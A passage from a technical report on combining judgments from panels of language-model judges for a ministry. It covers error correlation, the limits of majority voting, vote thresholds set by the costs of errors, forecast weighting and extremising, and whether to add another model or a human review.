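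On the questions with known standard errors, Astra's mean squared error was 0.0236, of which 0.0091 was sampling error in the published results. If a second model was equally accurate and its judgment errors were independent of Astra's, the two models' measured errors would still have a correlation of about 0.0091/0.0236, or 0.39, assuming that neither model is biased.

When the same model was given the same request repeatedly, its forecasts had an average correlation of 0.97, so repeated runs would add little to a panel. Vivalt doesn't report how correlated different models' errors are, but the study's replication package contains their forecasts, so the ministry could calculate this now. It would need to subtract the sampling error and treat the questions from each paper as a cluster. If each of the 36 papers counted as one independent question, an estimated correlation of 0.6 would have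 a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.78.

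## Choosing panel size, weights and voting rules when the correlation is uncertain

The ministry knows only that its judges' signed-error correlation probably lies between 0.21 and 0.82, but it has to decide now how many judges to use and how to combine their answers. (The worked examples in this section are invented unless they come from a named study.)

### The limit on a very large majority

To study panels that vote, Li and Hai had 28 language models approve or reject items in four tasks: checking claims against evidence, maths solutions, computer programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each task had 357 to 400 items. Every model voted on every item four times, once at the least random setting and three times with some randomness, which gave 174,384 votes. All the items had known labels, so the votes were not forecasts.

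Repeated samples of one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, so taking the majority of three samples gained almost nothing. The average latent correlation between open models from different families was 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that didn't.

Their one-factor model shows how such correlations affect a majority vote. The score behind each verdict is again √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε, where all the judges share W. Suppose every judge is right 80% of the time.

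1. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Since 80% lies below 0.84, a judge is right when its score is below 0.84. In general, the cutoff is Φ⁻¹(p) for judges that are right with probability p.
2. Each item has one value of W. A high value means that the item misleads everyone to some extent.
3. Once W is fixed, the judges' remaining errors are independent, and each judge is right with probability Φ((0.84 − √ρ × W) / √(1 − ρ)).
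4. In a very large panel, the share of judges that are right equals this probability. The majority is wrong when the share falls below half, which happens when W is above 0.84/√ρ.

The error rate of an infinitely large majority is therefore

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

| Latent correlation | One judge | Majority of five | Infinitely large majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5.8% | 0% |
| 0.21 | 20% | 10.1% | 3.3% |
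| 0.6 | 20% | 16.0% | 13.9% |
| 0.82 | 20% | 18.4% | 17.6% |

Adding judges to a panel of five is worthwhile at a correlation of 0.21, but at 0.82 no number of extra judges would reduce the error rate by even one percentage point. The ministry can't look up its own row in the table because its interval is for the correlation between signed errors, and the table uses latent correlations. We can't infer the latent correlation from a forecasting study that reports a signed-error correlation of 0.77 either. The table only illustrates how sensitive a majority's accuracy is to shared error.

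Real committees also gain less from size when some members are weak. When Li and Hai enlarged committees from three members to 25, loss fell by 11% to 21% on three of the tasks but rose by 3% on maths, where many of the smaller models were close to guessing.

### How many votes to require

A simple majority makes sense if wrongly approving a bad policy is about as costly as wrongly rejecting a good one. Li and Hai combine the two costs with the frequency of bad proposals in one number:

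κ = (share of bad proposals × cost of approving one) / (share of good proposals × cost of rejecting one)

If good and bad proposals are equally common and a wrong approval does ten times as much harm as a wrong rejection, κ is 10. A given number of approvals then justifies going ahead only if a good proposal is at least ten times as likely as a bad one to receive that number.

The table gives this ratio for five judges that each approve 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones.

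| Votes to approve | Ratio if judges are independent | Ratio at a latent correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 of 5 | 64 | 3.6 |
| 5 of 5 | 1,024 | 15 |

With κ at 10, a ministry that assumed independence would approve a proposal with four of five votes, but at a correlation of 0.6 it should require all five. If a wrong rejection counts as a loss of 1, the ministry would expect a total loss of 0.33 from using the four-vote rule on one good and one bad proposal, but the expected loss at that correlation is 1.14. It would be 0.81 if the ministry required five votes and 1 if it rejected both proposals. If κ were 20, even a unanimous vote wouldn't justify approval.

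Li and Hai tested how much this matters. They estimated each model's approval rates and the correlations on half the items, chose a voting threshold for each committee, and measured the loss on the other half, using values of κ from 0.25 to 4.

| Rule | Loss on held-out items (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Best threshold if judges were independent | 52.50 |
| Best threshold given the estimated correlations | 50.77 |

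Accounting for costs and approval rates provided 82% of the total improvement, and accounting for correlation provided the other 18%. The gain from correlation was 1.73 points, with a 95% interval of 0.68 to 2.33. The two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases, but the difference often had little effect on the loss. The ministry should therefore settle the relative cost of its two possible mistakes before it spends much on measuring correlation. Correlation could matter more at larger values of κ than Li and Hai tested, as in the example above.

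### When unanimity is weaker evidence

More votes for a proposal are normally better evidence that it is good. This can fail if judges' errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. Suppose five judges each approve good proposals 80% of the time, independently. One bad proposal in ten comes with misleading evidence that convinces all five judges, and each judge independently approves one in nine of the other bad proposals. Each judge therefore approves 20% of bad proposals overall.

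Unanimous approval is then only 3.3 times as common among good proposals as among bad ones, while four votes out of five are about 670 times as common. A single dissenting vote rules out the proposals that mislead every judge. Li and Hai give an example in which a 9–0 vote is weaker evidence of quality than an 8–1 vote. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect in archaeological and legal evidence, where agreement that looks too perfect may point to a failure of the whole system.

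The effect may be rare, because under Li and Hai's model it requires the average correlations for good and bad items to differ, and theirs were almost equal. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had 21 combinations of model and prompt check labels on product descriptions, then had an expert review a sample of 400 majority verdicts. The expert overturned 12 of 300 split verdicts and none of 100 unanimous ones. But the sample included only cases where the majority agreed with the product's existing label, which made mistakes less likely, and even zero out of 100 is compatible with an error rate of about 3%. In Kohli's panel, by contrast, unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. The ministry should have people check a random sample of unanimous approvals as well as the cases on which its judges disagree.

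### Weights for probability forecasts

When judges give probabilities, the ministry can average them equally or give some judges more weight. If two judges are unbiased and their weights add up to 1, the weight on judge A that minimises squared error is

(σ_B² − ρσ_Aσ_B) / (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the judges' errors. If the judges are equally accurate, the answer is 50% whatever the correlation is.

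If B's standard deviation is 10% larger than A's, A's best weight is 57% at a correlation of 0.3 but 96% at 0.9. The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors, which is small when the errors are nearly the same, so a small change in the estimates changes the weight a lot. With 20 independent questions and a correlation of 0.9, chance alone typically produces a 10% difference between the estimated standard deviations of two equally good judges, so the ministry could easily give 96% of the weight to either one.

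Adding judges means estimating more weights, which leaves more room for error. For five equally accurate judges with normally distributed errors, estimating the weights from 20 independent questions adds about 29% to the error variance of the combined forecast. The table compares the results with one judge's error variance.

| Signed-error correlation | Equal weights | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
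| 0.21 | 37% | 47% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 87% |
| 0.82 | 86% | 110% |

At the top of the ministry's range, a panel with estimated weights would be less accurate than a single judge. *Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts* found the same problem in simulations and in GNP predictions from four well-known forecasters, and recommends a simple average in practice. Douven's trained weights beat a simple average, but that average was worse than always answering 50%.

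Estimated weights can still be useful if the ministry shrinks them towards equality. *Flexible global forecast combinations* (2022) describes one method, which adds the same amount to every judge's estimated variance before calculating the weights. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, adding an amount equal to A's variance cuts A's weight from 96% to 55%. As the amount grows, the weights approach equality. The ministry could also forbid negative weights. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) shows that this has a similar effect to shrinking the estimated covariances.

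A Bayesian version combines the estimated covariance matrix with a prior. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, credits this approach to Clemen and Winkler. The ministry could start with a prior of equal variances and a common correlation, which by itself gives equal weights.

Equal weights can be optimal even when the correlations between judges differ. According to *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), they are optimal when each judge's error variance plus its error covariances with the other judges adds up to the same total (equivalently, when the error covariance matrix has an eigenvector of all ones). Four equally accurate judges in two pairs, each pair with its own search system, meet this condition. If three of five judges run on one base model, the totals differ, so the ministry has good reason to give each of those three less weight,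 even before any question resolves.

A single broken judge can also distort a plain average. If four judges say 80% and the software records a failed answer from the fifth as 0%, the average falls to 64% but the median stays at 80%. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) found that the software couldn't read up to a third of the answers that the smallest of their 13 models gave on one set of prompts. They recommend the geometric median, which for a single probability is the ordinary median, though averaging worked better in their tests for ordinary random error. The median doesn't help if most judges fail together, and the correlation between judges' failures in their study was 0.45 to 0.53.

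### When to push an average towards 0 or 1

If all five judges say 80%, the best combined forecast may be higher than 80%. If yes and no were equally likely before anyone looked at the evidence, each judge's evidence favours yes by four to one. If the judges have entirely separate evidence, the odds multiply to 4⁵, or 1,024 to one, and the combined forecast should be 99.9%. If they all read the same documents and learned the same economics, the evidence counts once and the forecast should stay at 80%.

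Moving the average in this way is called extremising. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) derives how far to move it under several assumptions about what the forecasters know. In one of its models, k similar forecasters each get a weight of 1/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) after a change of scale. The weights add up to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), which has the same form as the effective number of judges. But ρ here is the correlation between the forecasters' information, so the ministry can't use its error correlation.

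Sometimes the best forecast is less extreme than the average. In another of their examples, two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default, with no prior knowledge of the default rate. Each has seen two past loans, one of which they both saw. The first expert saw two defaults and says 75%, while the second saw one default and says 50%. The average is 62.5%, but it counts the shared default twice. Together the experts saw three loans, two of which defaulted, which supports a forecast of 60%.

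The direction also depends on the base rate, which is the probability before considering any of the judges' evidence. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10% and two judges with separate evidence both say 40%. Each judge's evidence multiplies the odds by six, so together they support 80%. A rule that pushes forecasts away from 50% would instead lower the forecast below 40%.

Extremising wrongly can be much worse than failing to extremise, depending on the scoring rule. If the ministry forecasts 99.9% when the right forecast is 80%, its expected Brier score is 0.04 worse, the same penalty as for forecasting 80% when 99.9% is right. On the logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors heavily, the expected penalty for the first mistake is about four times as large as for the second.

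Evidence from human forecasters fits this account. In *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates*, Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026) tested combination methods on 85 people's answers to 180 questions. Their method, which allows for correlation, was more accurate than methods that assume independence, and those methods were overconfident. Satopää and colleagues note that extremising usually improves averages, but that the averages of superforecaster teams often need little or none because these forecasters already agree closely and are probably near the best available forecast. The ministry's judges also agree closely, but this could be because they share errors. The ministry should leave the average at 80% unless the judges' saved documents show that they relied on different evidence.

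### A sixth model, a different model or a human review

Suppose the ministry can afford one change to its panel of five. It can add a sixth model that is as accurate as the others and equally correlated with them, add a less accurate model that makes different mistakes, or pay for a human review. We need some assumptions to compare them:

- The ministry loses €1 million on average from one judge's squared error, and its loss is proportional to the squared error of the combined forecast. Nobody is biased.
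- The different model's error variance is 1.5 times a current judge's, and the reviewer's is half a current judge's. Both have an error covariance with each current judge equal to 0.3 times a judge's variance.
- The ministry averages six models equally, but gives a reviewer's forecast half the weight.
- Running another model costs almost nothing, and a review costs €150,000.

The table shows the net benefit of each change compared with keeping the five judges.

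| Correlation among the five judges | Similar model | Different model | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | **€26,000** | −€13,000 | −€149,000 |
| 0.35 | **€22,000** | **€22,000** | −€65,000 |
| 0.6 | €13,000 | €83,000 | **€85,000** |
| 0.82 | €6,000 | €137,000 | **€217,000** |

The similar model is best below a correlation of 0.35, the different model between 0.35 and 0.59, and the review above 0.59. The ministry's estimate of 0.6 is just above the second boundary, so it does little to help the ministry choose between the different model and the review. The price of the review matters as much as the correlation. At €50,000, the review would be best for any correlation above about 0.33, and at €250,000 it would never be best within the ministry's range.

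Tests with known answers show that a more diverse panel isn't always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of six leading models had an average correlation of 0.44, while the correlation between a leading model and a weaker open one was only 0.07. Adding five open models to the six raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83 and the accuracy of the majority from 90.0% to 91.5%. Part of this gain in accuracy may come from avoiding ties, which are possible with six judges and which they counted as wrong. A panel of three leading models from three companies was right 93.3% of the time, although its effective number of judges was only 1.41.

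On a second dataset, where the leading models were hardly more accurate than the open ones, the mixed panel did best, scoring 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the three leading models. Aitchison and colleagues also found that diversity helped among models of similar accuracy. If the ministry does add a judge, a new model is likely to help more than a new prompt. In Scarinci and colleagues' study, three models with one prompt were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

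The ministry can choose between the similar and the different model without knowing the correlation. By the earlier relation between an average's squared error and the spread of its members' forecasts, the different model is the better sixth judge if

6 × (its extra squared error) < 5 × (its extra squared distance from the five judges' forecasts)

If the different model's Brier score, averaged over questions, is 0.03 worse than the similar model's, its mean squared distance from the current judges must be at least 0.036 greater for it to be as good an addition to the panel. The ministry can measure the distance on its long-run questions today, but it has to estimate the difference in accuracy from short-run questions and assume that the same difference holds for long-run ones.

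A human review is harder to value because its benefit depends on how accurate the panel's average is compared with the reviewer, which the forecasts can't show. In this example, every benefit changes linearly with the correlation, so a ministry that wants the best average result needs only its mean estimate of the correlation. The estimate of 0.68, which combined long-run and short-run questions, would favour the review. A ministry that mainly wants to avoid an expensive mistake should add the different model instead. For correlations between 0.21 and 0.82, that choice is at most €80,000 worse than the best one, compared with up to €175,000 for the review and €211,000 for the similar model.
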